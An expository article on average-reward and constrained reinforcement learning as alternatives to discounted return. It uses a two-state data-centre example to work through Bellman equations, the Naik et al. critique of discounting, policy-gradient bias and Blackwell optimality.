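# Average-reward and constrained reinforcement learning as alternatives to maximising discounted return

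## Markov decision processes, endless tasks and discounted return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. An agent that runs for months receives a very long stream of these numbers, and deciding which way of acting is best requires a rule for combining them into a single quantity. The most popular choice is the discounted return, a sum in which every reward counts for slightly less than the one before it. Two alternatives for agents that run indefinitely are to maximise the average reward per step, or to maximise reward while keeping certain other quantities below stated limits.

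### States, actions and policies

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is why the process is called "Markov". An MDP therefore consists of a set of states, a set of actions and two tables, p(s′|s, a) and r(s, a), which give the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s and the expected reward for that action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and is deterministic if it never randomises.

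Some tasks end, as a game of chess does at checkmate, so the rewards of one game, or episode, form a finite list that can be added up. Continuing tasks have no natural end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives as examples routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data centre. Networks were an early application of Markov decision processes. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* covers, among other decisions, the choice of another route when the direct one is unavailable.

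In the data centre example, each step lasts one minute. The state consists of the temperature readings, the server load and the weather outside. The actions are fan speeds and the flow of chilled water. The reward falls as electricity use rises, and falls sharply when servers overheat. A simplified version has two states, "normal" and "hot", and the operator follows one fixed policy. A normal minute has a 10% chance of being followed by a hot one, and a hot minute has a 50% chance of being followed by a normal one. The reward is 1 for a normal minute and −2 for a hot minute.

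How much of its life does this system spend overheated? In the long run, moves into the hot state must balance moves out of it, so 0.1 times the share of normal minutes equals 0.5 times the share of hot ones. The shares come out at 5/6 normal and 1/6 hot. These fractions are the policy's stationary distribution, written d(s). In general it is the set of shares that one more step leaves unchanged:

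d(s′) = Σₛ d(s) · P(s′|s)

where P(s′|s) is the probability that the policy takes the system from s to s′. Under mild conditions the shares are the same wherever the agent starts.

### Discounted return and the effective horizon

Write R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on for the rewards that follow the present moment. The discounted return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 the total is 100, so an agent that earns 1 on every step for ever has the same return as one that earns 1 for a hundred steps, undiscounted, and then nothing. For this reason 1/(1−γ) serves as a rough measure of how far ahead the objective reaches, its effective horizon.

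| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ), in steps | Weight of a reward delayed by that many steps | Steps that carry 99% of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.33 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 4,603 |

A reward exactly at the horizon still keeps about a third of its weight, but the weight shrinks quickly after that. If no reward exceeds M in size, ignoring everything after the first n steps changes the return by at most γⁿM/(1−γ) (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*). For the data centre with one-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward 24 hours away has a weight of about half a millionth, so an agent trained on that objective has practically no reason to cool the building overnight in preparation for a hot afternoon. A horizon of one day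 would need γ of about 0.9993.

The choice of γ can determine which policy is best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) illustrate this in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that chooses among three paths. Each path leads, after a delay, to a steady reward of 2, 10 or 11 per step, with longer delays for larger rewards. At γ = 0.9 the returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second path is best. At γ = 0.2 the first path is best. Rewards on the third path start one step later than on the second, so its return is higher only when 11γ > 10, which means γ above about 0.91. The third path has the highest average reward per step whatever the value of γ.

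The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy. The value function, v(s), gives the value of every state. In the two-state data centre with γ = 0.9, the normal state has a value of 5.78 and the hot state 1.09. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the reward it brings now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the normal state, this gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 5.78 + 0.1 × 1.09) = 5.78. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values of this kind and use them to choose or improve actions.

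As γ approaches 1 and the horizon lengthens, values grow, but the differences between them, which are what matter for choosing actions, change little. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a loop of three states, A to B to C and back to A, where only the move from A to B earns a reward, of 3. At γ = 0.8 the values of A and B are 6.15 and 3.93. At γ = 0.99 they are 101.01 and 98.99. The difference falls only from 2.22 to 2.02, but an agent learning from noisy data must now detect it between two values near 100.

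### Why discounting became standard

The simplest reason to discount is to keep the return finite. In a continuing task, a policy that earns a reward of 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite undiscounted return, so their returns can't be used to rank them. If every reward has magnitude at most M and the discount factor γ is below 1, the discounted return has magnitude at most M/(1−γ).

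A second reason matters more to the people who design algorithms. The usual way to compute the best achievable values is to start from any guess v and update it again and again. The update B replaces each state's value with the best that any action offers according to the present guess:

(Bv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This update is a contraction, which means that it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor below 1. Here the factor is γ: if two guesses v and w differ by at most some amount in every state, then Bv and Bw differ by at most γ times that amount. It is easy to see why. For any one action the reward term is the same in both updates and cancels. What remains is γ times an average of the differences between v and w, and an average cannot exceed the largest thing in it. Taking the best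 action in each case cannot widen the gap either. It follows that exactly one set of values stays put under the update, and that every starting guess converges to it.

The data centre has one fixed policy, so there is no maximum to take and the same argument applies. If the initial guess is zero for both states, the larger error is 5.78. One update cuts it to 4.78 and a second to 4.15, and after fifty the contraction guarantees that less than 1% of the original error remains. Without γ there is no such guarantee. Two guesses that differ by 5 in every state still differ by 5 after one undiscounted update, or after a thousand. Dewanto and Gallagher note that basic value iteration, the procedure just described, may fail to converge at all for the average-reward problem. With discounting, the last column of the table above is also the number of updates guaranteed to cut the error to 1%, so a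 longer horizon means slower computation.

The same paper describes two further conveniences of discounting. The theory of discounted reward holds for every finite MDP, whereas average-reward methods have to know or assume something about how the states connect. For example, if a robot can get permanently stuck on either of two floors, its long-run average reward depends on which floor it ends up on, and a method that assumes one average for the whole system will give wrong results. Discounting also reduces the noise that distant rewards add to an algorithm's estimates, but adds some systematic error.

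In some cases γ describes something real. If the process stops with probability 1−γ on every step, whatever the agent does, then a reward t steps away arrives with probability γᵗ, and the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. Here γ is the chance of surviving one more step, and the effective horizon is the expected lifetime. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant γ misdescribes any system whose chance of stopping depends on its state or on the agent's actions, such as a robot that is more likely to crash if it drives recklessly. The other reading comes from economics, where money now is worth more than money later. A discount factor γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, about 1% for γ = 0.99.

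Neither interpretation fits the data centre, because no operator's money loses 1% of its value every minute and few operators expect a 1% chance of permanent shutdown every minute. In such a task, γ is a setting of the algorithm, and Dewanto and Gallagher call it an artificial discount factor. In 1996, Kaelbling and colleagues listed interest, survival and "a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum" as possible interpretations of γ. They gave mathematical tractability as a dominant reason for the attention the discounted model had received.

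### Function approximation

Everything so far assumes that the agent can store a separate value, or a separate choice of action, for each state. This is impractical for a real data centre. Twenty sensors with ten possible readings each already give 10²⁰ states, far more than a table in any one computer could hold, and the agent would never visit most of them. Practical systems therefore use function approximation, in which a model with a limited number of adjustable parameters, today usually a neural network, takes the state as input and produces a value or a set of action probabilities. This lets the agent generalise what it learns in one state to similar ones, but the model cannot represent every possible policy. All states share the same parameters, so a change that improves behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. A table can always represent a policy that is best from every state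 at once, but among the policies a model can represent there may be none, and Naik and colleagues' 2019 argument against discounting starts from this fact.

### The two alternatives

The average reward, or gain, of a policy π is its long-run reward per step:

g(π) = limₙ→∞ (1/n) · E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]

where E denotes the expected value. When the stationary distribution exists, this is the same as weighting each state's reward by the share of time spent there, so the data-centre policy above has an average of 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = 0.5. No γ appears, and a reward next year counts as much as one in the next minute. The measure suits continuing tasks only. In a task that ends, and earns nothing afterwards, every policy has a long-run average of zero. Rewards from any early stretch also vanish from the average, and a second quantity, the bias, exists to pick them up.

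The other alternative keeps one objective but adds limits. Alongside the reward, the agent receives one or more separate signals called costs, and the problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ b₁, …, Cₖ(π) ≤ bₖ

where J(π) is the policy's reward, each C is the total or average of one cost, and each b is the limit on it. This is a constrained MDP. Reward and costs may be discounted or averaged, so a constrained problem can also be an average-reward problem. In the data centre, the cost could be 1 for every hot minute and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.1 on its average. The policy above is hot one minute in six and breaks that limit, however good its reward.

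### A short history

Both alternatives come from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions in business and engineering, and the average-reward criterion is about as old as the MDP. Bellman studied discounted problems in the 1950s. Howard (1960) examined average reward as a way to avoid the infinite sum, and introduced policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The book's running example is a toymaker, but Howard (2002) recalled that he had worked out the method over about six months in connection with a project for the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company, and that the company's confidentiality had forced him to publish with artificial examples.

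In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell called the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult" than the discounted one and studied it by letting the discount factor approach 1. He showed that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such policies are now called Blackwell-optimal.

Howard and Blackwell assumed that the transition probabilities were known. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't know them and has to learn from experience. The algorithms that became popular for this used discounting, above all Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, asked whether the field used discounting "out of desire or necessity" and answered that it was neither. He proposed R-learning, the first average-reward learning algorithm,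 which is modelled on Q-learning but maximises undiscounted reward. He reported large improvements over Q-learning in some simple cases. According to *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020), neither R-learning nor an algorithm that Singh published a year later came with a proof of convergence.

The standard reference on constrained problems is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which treats systems where a single controller has several aims at once, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Negating that cost turns it into a reward and gives the form used above.

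## Why discounting was challenged for tasks that never end

In 1993 Schwartz asked whether reinforcement learning needed discounting. In 2019 Naik and colleagues went further and argued that the usual discounted formulation does not define an optimisation problem for continuing tasks. An optimisation problem consists of a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a single number, so that any two can be compared. In reinforcement learning the candidates are policies, and in an episodic task the number is the expected sum of rewards in an episode. Naik and colleagues argued that discounting does not give each policy such a number in a continuing task, and that this matters once the agent uses function approximation, as any large-scale agent must.

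### Best in every state at once

Discounting gives each policy a list of values, one for each state. The standard definition of an optimal policy π* requires it to win on every line of the list:

v(π*, s) ≥ v(π, s) for every state s and every policy π

This definition gives only a partial order, because it does not rank two policies if each has the higher value in some states. This is not a problem for an agent that stores a separate choice for each state, since Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy attains the highest value in all states at once. But a neural network can represent only some policies, and usually not one that is best in every state. The agent then has to look for the best representable policy, which may not exist under this definition.

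The two-state data centre illustrates this numerically if the operator has two fan settings. With low fans, the system behaves as before. High fans cost an extra 0.25 a minute in electricity and raise the chance of recovery from a hot minute from 50% to 90%, but do nothing to prevent hot minutes. The sensible policy is to run the fans low in normal minutes and high in hot ones. Now suppose a simple controller must use the same setting in both states. At γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

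| Policy | Value of the normal state | Value of the hot state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans always low | 5.78 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| Fans always high | 4.80 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| Low when normal, high when hot (not representable) | 7.08 | 3.83 | 0.68 |

The last policy beats the other two in both states, and an agent with a table would find it. The one-setting controller has to choose between the first two. Low fans are better if the system is currently normal and high fans are better if it is hot, so neither policy is best in both states. Randomising between the settings does not help, because the value of the normal state is highest when the fans are never high, while that of the hot state is highest when the controller picks high fans about three-quarters of the time.

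The difficulty was already known for agents whose sensors cannot tell certain states apart, which restricts their policies much as a small model does. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan constructed a problem with four states, three distinguishable observations and a single decision between two actions. Making one action more likely raised the value of one observation and lowered the value of another, so no policy was best for every observation at once. They proposed defining the value of a whole distribution over states instead.

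### Averaging over the states

The natural repair is to collapse the list of values into a weighted average,

J(π) = Σₛ μ(s) · v(π, s)

where the weights μ(s) add up to 1. Every policy now has one number and every pair is comparable. The weights determine which states the agent favours when it can't do its best in all of them, so everything depends on where they come from.

The weights could come from the start of the task, with μ(s) the probability that the agent begins in state s. In the data centre, low fans then score higher if the chance of a normal first minute is above 42%, and high fans score higher if it is below. A building switched on during a heatwave would run its fans high permanently, although high fans earn less per minute in the long run. Naik and colleagues objected that this weighting overemphasises the early part of an agent's life, and that a long-lived agent may never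 see its start states again. *Classical Policy Gradient*, also from 2019, raises a related concern about episodic tasks. With function approximation, good decisions in the initial state can conflict with good decisions later, particularly when γ is small and episodes begin in only a few states.

A designer could instead choose the weights by hand. For a fixed γ, this means maximising short-term reward from selected states, which the designer has to specify because the agent can't learn them from experience. Naik and colleagues accepted that such an objective might suit some applications, but regarded it as an extension of reinforcement learning because it evaluates the agent on a second MDP with the same transitions and a different start.

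The remaining candidate is the stationary distribution d(s), the share of time that the policy spends in each state. These weights do reflect the life the agent will lead. To see what they do to the objective, write X for the weighted average Σₛ d(s) v(π, s) and replace each value with the right-hand side of its Bellman equation:

X = Σₛ d(s) r(s) + γ Σₛ d(s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s) v(π, s′)

where r(s) is the policy's expected reward in state s. The first sum is the average reward g(π). In the second, d(s) P(s′|s) summed over s gives d(s′), because one more step leaves the stationary shares unchanged. What remains of the second term is γ Σₛ′ d(s′) v(π, s′), or γX. Hence X = g(π) + γX, and

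X = g(π) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same constant, so policies rank by average reward whatever γ is. In the data centre at γ = 0.9, low fans score 5/6 × 5.78 + 1/6 × 1.09 = 5.0 and high fans score 0.9 × 4.80 + 0.1 × 1.80 = 4.5. At γ = 0.99, the scores are 50 and 45.

If the agent's first state follows the stationary distribution of policy π, so does every later state, and the expected reward on every step is the average reward g(π). Discounting then only multiplies g(π) by a constant that is the same for every policy. Naik and colleagues pointed out that this is true of any discounting scheme that ignores the state and whose weights have a finite sum. It is not true of hyperbolic discounting, whose weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite.

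### Why discounted algorithms still miss the average

Naik and colleagues warned that the identity does not mean any discounted algorithm, run with any γ, will collect the highest average reward. The weights d(s) change with the policy, and an algorithm such as Q-learning does not account for that change. In each state it picks the action with the highest discounted value, so with a small enough γ it will choose a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 five steps later, even if the larger reward gives the better average.

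Methods that improve a policy by adjusting its parameters have the same blind spot, and here one can write down the missing piece. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest, and let q(s, a) be the discounted return after taking action a in state s. Dewanto and Gallagher set out the gradient of the average reward as a sum of two terms:

∇g = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) + (1 − γ) Σₛ d(s) v(s) ∇log d(s)

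The first term makes an action more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow it, and an agent can estimate this term from its own experience. The second term measures how a change of policy shifts the share of time spent in each state. This is difficult to calculate without knowing the transition probabilities, so most methods leave it out. The omission matters less for long horizons. Values grow as γ approaches 1, but the part that grows is the same in every state and cancels, because the shares always sum to 1. The rest of the second term shrinks in proportion to 1−γ.

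*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) gives a similar result for the undiscounted total reward. The usual update again equals the true gradient minus an error term, and the bias has an upper bound proportional to 1−γ. On this reading, the goal is undiscounted, and a lower γ gives up some accuracy to make learning easier.

### The update that policy gradient programs follow

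If common algorithms do not maximise the average reward, do they at least maximise the discounted return? For a popular family of them, Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, showed that there is no guarantee of it. The family consists of policy gradient methods, which nudge a policy's parameters along an estimated gradient. Theory gives the correct direction for the discounted return from the start state:

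E[ Σₜ γᵗ · q(Sₜ, Aₜ) · ∇log π(Aₜ|Sₜ) ]

Discounting enters the formula twice. Inside q, it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after an action. The outer factor γᵗ also reduces the weight of actions taken long after the start. Many programs keep the inner discount and omit the outer one. This is understandable, because at γ = 0.99 the correct formula gives a decision at step 1,000 a weight of about 0.00004, so the agent would learn almost nothing from most of its experience.

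Could the altered update be the exact gradient of some other sensible objective? Nota and Thomas proved that it need not be the gradient of anything. Their test relies on a fact of calculus. If a smooth function has two parameters, differentiating by the first and then the second gives the same result as the reverse order. In their example, the agent in state 1 can either end the episode or move to state 2, where one of the two actions earns a reward of 1. Parameter θ₁ controls the probability σ(θ₁) of moving on, and θ₂ the probability σ(θ₂) of then taking the rewarded action. The update without the outer discount has the components

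F₁ = γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂) and F₂ = σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. Differentiating F₁ by θ₂ gives γ σ′(θ₁) σ′(θ₂), and differentiating F₂ by θ₁ gives the same expression without the γ. The two agree only if γ = 1, so for any smaller γ no function has this update as its gradient.

Some useful learning rules follow no gradient and still converge to a good answer, so Nota and Thomas also examined where this update can end up. In their second example, one parameter sets the probability of action a₁ in every state. In the first state, a₁ earns 1 and its alternative a₂ earns −1. In the second state, a₁ earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, whereas a₂ earns 2 and leads to a reward of −100. With γ = 0 the agent counts only immediate rewards, and a₁ is better in the start state as well as far better in the long run. But the update without the outer discount gives both states equal weight. It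 pushes the policy towards a₂ in the second state twice as strongly as towards a₁ in the first, so the policy moves towards always choosing a₂. Its discounted return tends to −1 and its undiscounted return to −99, each the lowest that any policy can obtain. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and state that similar examples exist for long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher.

Such cases arise only when several states share parameters, as they do under function approximation. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also gives an example, with states that look alike to the agent, in which weighting states without discounting leads to a much worse result.

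Nota and Thomas then checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a widely used code library, and found that all eight omitted the outer discount. Only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed this out, and two contained false statements about the gradient. In their original abstract, Nota and Thomas wrote that most policy gradient methods "do not optimize the discounted objective". In a revision of October 2026, they narrowed the claim to say that the update need not equal that objective's gradient. Their theorem concerns episodic tasks, exact values of q and data from the current policy. It does not cover algorithms that learn from stored experience or add a bonus for randomness, nor the fixed-batch objectives that the algorithms PPO and TRPO optimise between rounds of data collection.

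So the result does not bear directly on continuing tasks. It shows that "maximises discounted return" can be a poor description of what programs do, even where the discounted return from the start state is a good objective. The counterexamples also do not show how often such failures occur. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the outer discount have remained effective in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

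### The case for keeping a discount

A defender of discounting can begin with the start-state objective, which Naik and colleagues dismissed rather quickly. It is a proper optimisation problem. *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives it as a single expression,

J(π) = αᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where α lists the start probabilities, P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, r lists the expected rewards and I is the identity matrix. The result is one number for each policy, so any two representable policies are comparable, with or without function approximation. This is also the objective that the theory of discounted policy gradients uses. The title of the 2019 paper, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, is therefore true of the definition that demands a win in every state, and false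 of discounting in general. The objection to the start-state objective has to be that it is the wrong objective for a task without end. Dewanto and Gallagher make the milder point that a policy which is best from one start may not be best from another.

Whether the discounted start-state objective is wrong depends on the task. Suppose γ is the constant chance that a run survives each step, so that a run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average and its expected total reward is the discounted return J(π). If a new run begins from the start distribution whenever one stops, the average reward per step over many runs is (1−γ)·J(π). Maximising J(π) therefore also maximises average reward in a world that keeps restarting. In the data centre with γ = 0.9 and a normal start, low fans earn an average of 0.578 per minute if the world keeps restarting and 0.5 if it never restarts.

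Some systems do restart. Dewanto and Gallagher mention robots that somebody switches off, engines that fail because of the weather, and living organisms that die. If such events happen at a constant rate that the agent can't influence, γ is part of the problem's description, the system does return to its start states, and the 2019 objection does not apply. This defence of discounting does not cover an artificial discount factor such as the data centre's.

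The other defence concerns learning from limited data. An agent with few observations has a faulty picture of the world, and a long horizon magnifies the faults. Suppose the agent estimates the transition probabilities, and that for each state the errors in these estimates add up to at most ε. If no reward exceeds M in size, no value exceeds M/(1−γ), so wrong probabilities add at most γεM/(1−γ) to the error in a state's value. The state also inherits γ times the error in the values of the states that follow. If E is the largest error, then E ≤ γE + γεM/(1−γ), which gives

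E ≤ γεM / (1−γ)²

With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where values can be at most 10, and 99 at γ = 0.99, where values can be at most 100. This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel, but it shows why a shortsighted agent may choose better actions than a farsighted one with the same poor data. A regulariser keeps a model from fitting the noise in a small sample, and a low discount factor can act as one.

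With a lower γ, the agent solves a different problem. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a bound by Petrik and Scherrer (2008) on the loss from planning with γ when the right discount factor is some larger γ′. The bound is M times the difference between the two effective horizons, or 90M when 0.9 is used in place of 0.99. This is a weak guarantee, since the best possible value is 100M. But Petrik and Scherrer argued that when rewards are rare, lowering γ reduces the error from approximate values by more than it adds through shortsightedness. Jiang, Singh and Tewari refined the bound in 2016 and found that the loss does not always fall as γ rises, so there is no simple rule for choosing γ.

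This is a strong argument for treating γ as a setting of the learning algorithm, but not for making discounted return the goal. An engineer who lowers γ to 0.95 because the trained agent then earns more per step is using the average reward to judge γ. Naik and colleagues had written that discounting might form part of an algorithm for continuing tasks, with γ as a tuning parameter that does not affect the objective. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, much of the field already works this way in effect, because researchers train with a discount and then report the undiscounted reward over test runs of fixed length, which is closer to an average reward than to a discounted return.

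### How much of the challenge stands

Dewanto and Gallagher catalogued the merits of discounting in detail but favoured the average reward where discounting has no basis in the task. As part of their evidence, they mapped policy quality in three small environments, over policies with two adjustable parameters. The parameters that maximised the discounted return also maximised the average reward only when γ reached a critical level, which differed between environments. Below that level, the policy with the best average reward was only a local peak on the discounted map, so an algorithm that fully maximised discounted return would move away from it. They also found substitutes for the benefits of γ. A variant of value iteration that subtracts a reference value on each update restores convergence, and shorter test runs or a baseline subtracted from the returns can control noise.

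Keeping discounting but raising γ above about 0.964 removes the conflict between the two policies in the data centre. At γ = 0.99, for example, low fans have the higher value in both states, 50.8 against 45.3 and 45.9 against 42.3. Naik and colleagues gave two reasons why pushing γ close to 1 fails in practice. Algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1, and the threshold depends on how the environment works, which the agent does not know.

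Later work has partly fixed the instability. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, reports that if standard discounted algorithms subtract an estimate of the average reward from each reward, their performance does not degrade even as γ tends to 1. The critical level is still unknown, although this matters less if a very high γ is practical. The fix also partly supports the case against discounting, because it requires a discounted algorithm to estimate the average reward. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, still present the 2019 argument, including its claim that discounting is fundamentally incompatible with function approximation in continuing tasks. That claim is too strong, given the start-state objective. They add that discounted solutions are sensitive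 to where the agent starts, which is true whenever γ is below the critical level.

The average reward has a similar weakness, which does not appear in the 2019 argument because of its assumption that each policy settles into one stationary distribution wherever it starts. Naik's thesis gives an example with two separate groups of states, in which a single policy earns 1 per step if it starts in the left group and −1 if it starts in the right. The average reward is then a list of numbers, one for each group. One policy can have the higher average on the left and another on the right, so policies are again only partially ordered. The usual remedy is to assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. This is plausible for a data centre that can always cool down again, but much less so for a robot that can break. Kazemi and colleagues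 studied agents that must satisfy a formal rule about their long-run behaviour, and tracked progress on the rule by adding a component to the state. They found that this addition can destroy the communicating property even when the original environment has it, and had to design their reward scheme to preserve it.

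## How the average-reward criterion changes the optimal policy

Because the average reward leaves out whatever a policy earns or loses before it settles down, an agent that maximises it will wait for a larger reward when a discounted agent would not. It will also accept a large one-time loss for a tiny permanent improvement and avoid even the smallest risk of a permanent loss. The gain and the bias make these changes easy to calculate.

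### Gain, bias and the Bellman equation

In the data centre with low fans the gain g is 0.5, but the rewards do not arrive at an even 0.5 a minute. A system that starts in the normal state tends to earn more than 0.5 at first, and one that starts hot tends to earn less, until the influence of the start fades. The bias of a state adds up this early excess or shortfall:

h(s) = E[(R₁ − g) + (R₂ − g) + (R₃ − g) + …], starting from s

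If the rewards repeat in a fixed cycle, the running total never settles, and the bias is its average. With low fans the bias is 0.83 for the normal state and −4.17 for the hot one, so a system that starts hot earns 5 units less reward than one that starts normal, however long it runs.

Gain and bias together nearly determine the discounted value when γ is close to 1:

v(s) ≈ g/(1−γ) + h(s)

At γ = 0.99 this approximation gives 50.83 for the normal state and 45.83 for the hot one, while the exact values are 50.83 and 45.86. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) defines the optimal bias in the same way, as the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the best discounted value minus the best gain divided by 1−γ.

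The average-reward Bellman equation links the two quantities:

g + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) ]

The right-hand side is the reward for an action plus the expected bias of the next state, with no discount. The g on the left is the average reward the agent could have earned in the same step. An action is therefore worth taking only if its reward plus the expected increase in bias is at least g.

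The data centre with a free choice of fan setting in each state has two such equations and three unknowns, g and the two biases. Adding the same number to both biases leaves the equations true, so only their difference matters. Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, describes the usual remedy, which is to set one state's bias to zero. With the hot state's bias at zero, the solution is g = 0.675 and a bias of 3.25 for the normal state. In a hot minute, low fans are worth −2 + 0.5 × 3.25 = −0.375 and high fans −2.25 + 0.9 × 3.25 = 0.675. In a normal minute, low fans are worth 3.925 and high fans 3.675. The best policy is therefore low when normal and high when hot, as before.

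### A small reward now or a larger one later

Naik and colleagues used a choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 later to argue against Q-learning. The agent stands at a junction between a left and a right loop, and each loop brings it back to choose again. Suppose each loop takes five steps, with the 1 arriving on the first step of the left loop and the 2 on the last step of the right loop. The left loop then averages 0.2 per step and the right loop 0.4, so an agent that maximises average reward always goes right.

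The Bellman equation gives the same answer with g = 0.4 and the junction's bias set to zero. Going left yields a reward of 1, followed by four steps with no reward. Subtracting the average reward of 0.4 for each of those four steps gives a value of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Going right yields nothing on the first step and a total of 2 over the next four, so the same subtraction gives 2 − 1.6 = 0.4.

A discounted agent compares a return of 1/(1−γ⁵) for left with 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵) for right. The returns are 1.49 and 1.22 at γ = 0.8, and 2.44 and 3.20 at γ = 0.9. The agent's preference switches from left to right where 2γ⁴ = 1, at γ ≈ 0.84.

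Gain and bias explain this number. At the junction, the left policy has a bias of 0.4, because its reward comes early in each loop, and the right policy has a bias of −0.8. Left therefore starts 1.2 ahead, but right gains 0.2 on it per step and catches up in about six steps. An effective horizon of six steps means γ ≈ 0.83, close to the exact answer. By the same estimate, a discounted agent in other problems chooses the policy with the higher gain once its horizon is longer than the bias deficit divided by the advantage in gain. If the two loops took 500 steps each, the switch would come at about γ = 0.9986.

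### How close to 1 is close enough?

Blackwell's theorem implies that every finite MDP has a last switch of this kind. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the argument. For a fixed policy, the discounted Bellman equations are linear, so each state's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies in a given state therefore either agree for every γ or cross at finitely many points. Because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, there is a last crossing below 1, after which the ranking of the policies in each state stays the same. The range of γ therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also notes. The two-loop problem has two segments, and always going right is optimal on the last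 one, which makes it the Blackwell-optimal policy. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward.

A designer could therefore keep a discounted algorithm and choose γ on the last segment. Grand-Clément and Petrik defined the required value, the Blackwell discount factor, as the smallest number above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. They pointed out that earlier work had often confused it with the point from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions with discounted returns of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards. But at γ = 0.75 the third action also returns exactly 1, and an algorithm run at that value might pick it. The third action is worse for any γ just above or below 0.75, so the Blackwell discount factor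 here is 0.75.

Trying different values of γ will not reliably find the threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik proved that, for any list of γ values of suitable length, there is an MDP in which the better of two policies changes at exactly those values. A policy that is best at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 may therefore not be best at 0.9999.

What they offered instead was a bound that holds for any MDP whose probabilities and rewards are fractions. The last crossing is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and so is the number 1. Two different roots of such a polynomial cannot lie arbitrarily close together, and this gives

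1 − γ_bw > 1 / (2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N)

where N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · r · m^(2S) · 4^S. Here S is the number of states, m is a common denominator of all the probabilities and rewards, and r is the largest numerator among the rewards. For the data centre, with S = 2, m = 20 and r = 45, the right-hand side is about 10⁻²⁸. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻²⁸ to 1. The true threshold for this problem is 0.19.

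*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a much better bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to much smaller polynomials. For the data centre, the bound is γ = 0.9991, a horizon of about 1,100 steps. It still worsens exponentially with the number of states, and for ten states with similar numbers it would require 1−γ of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

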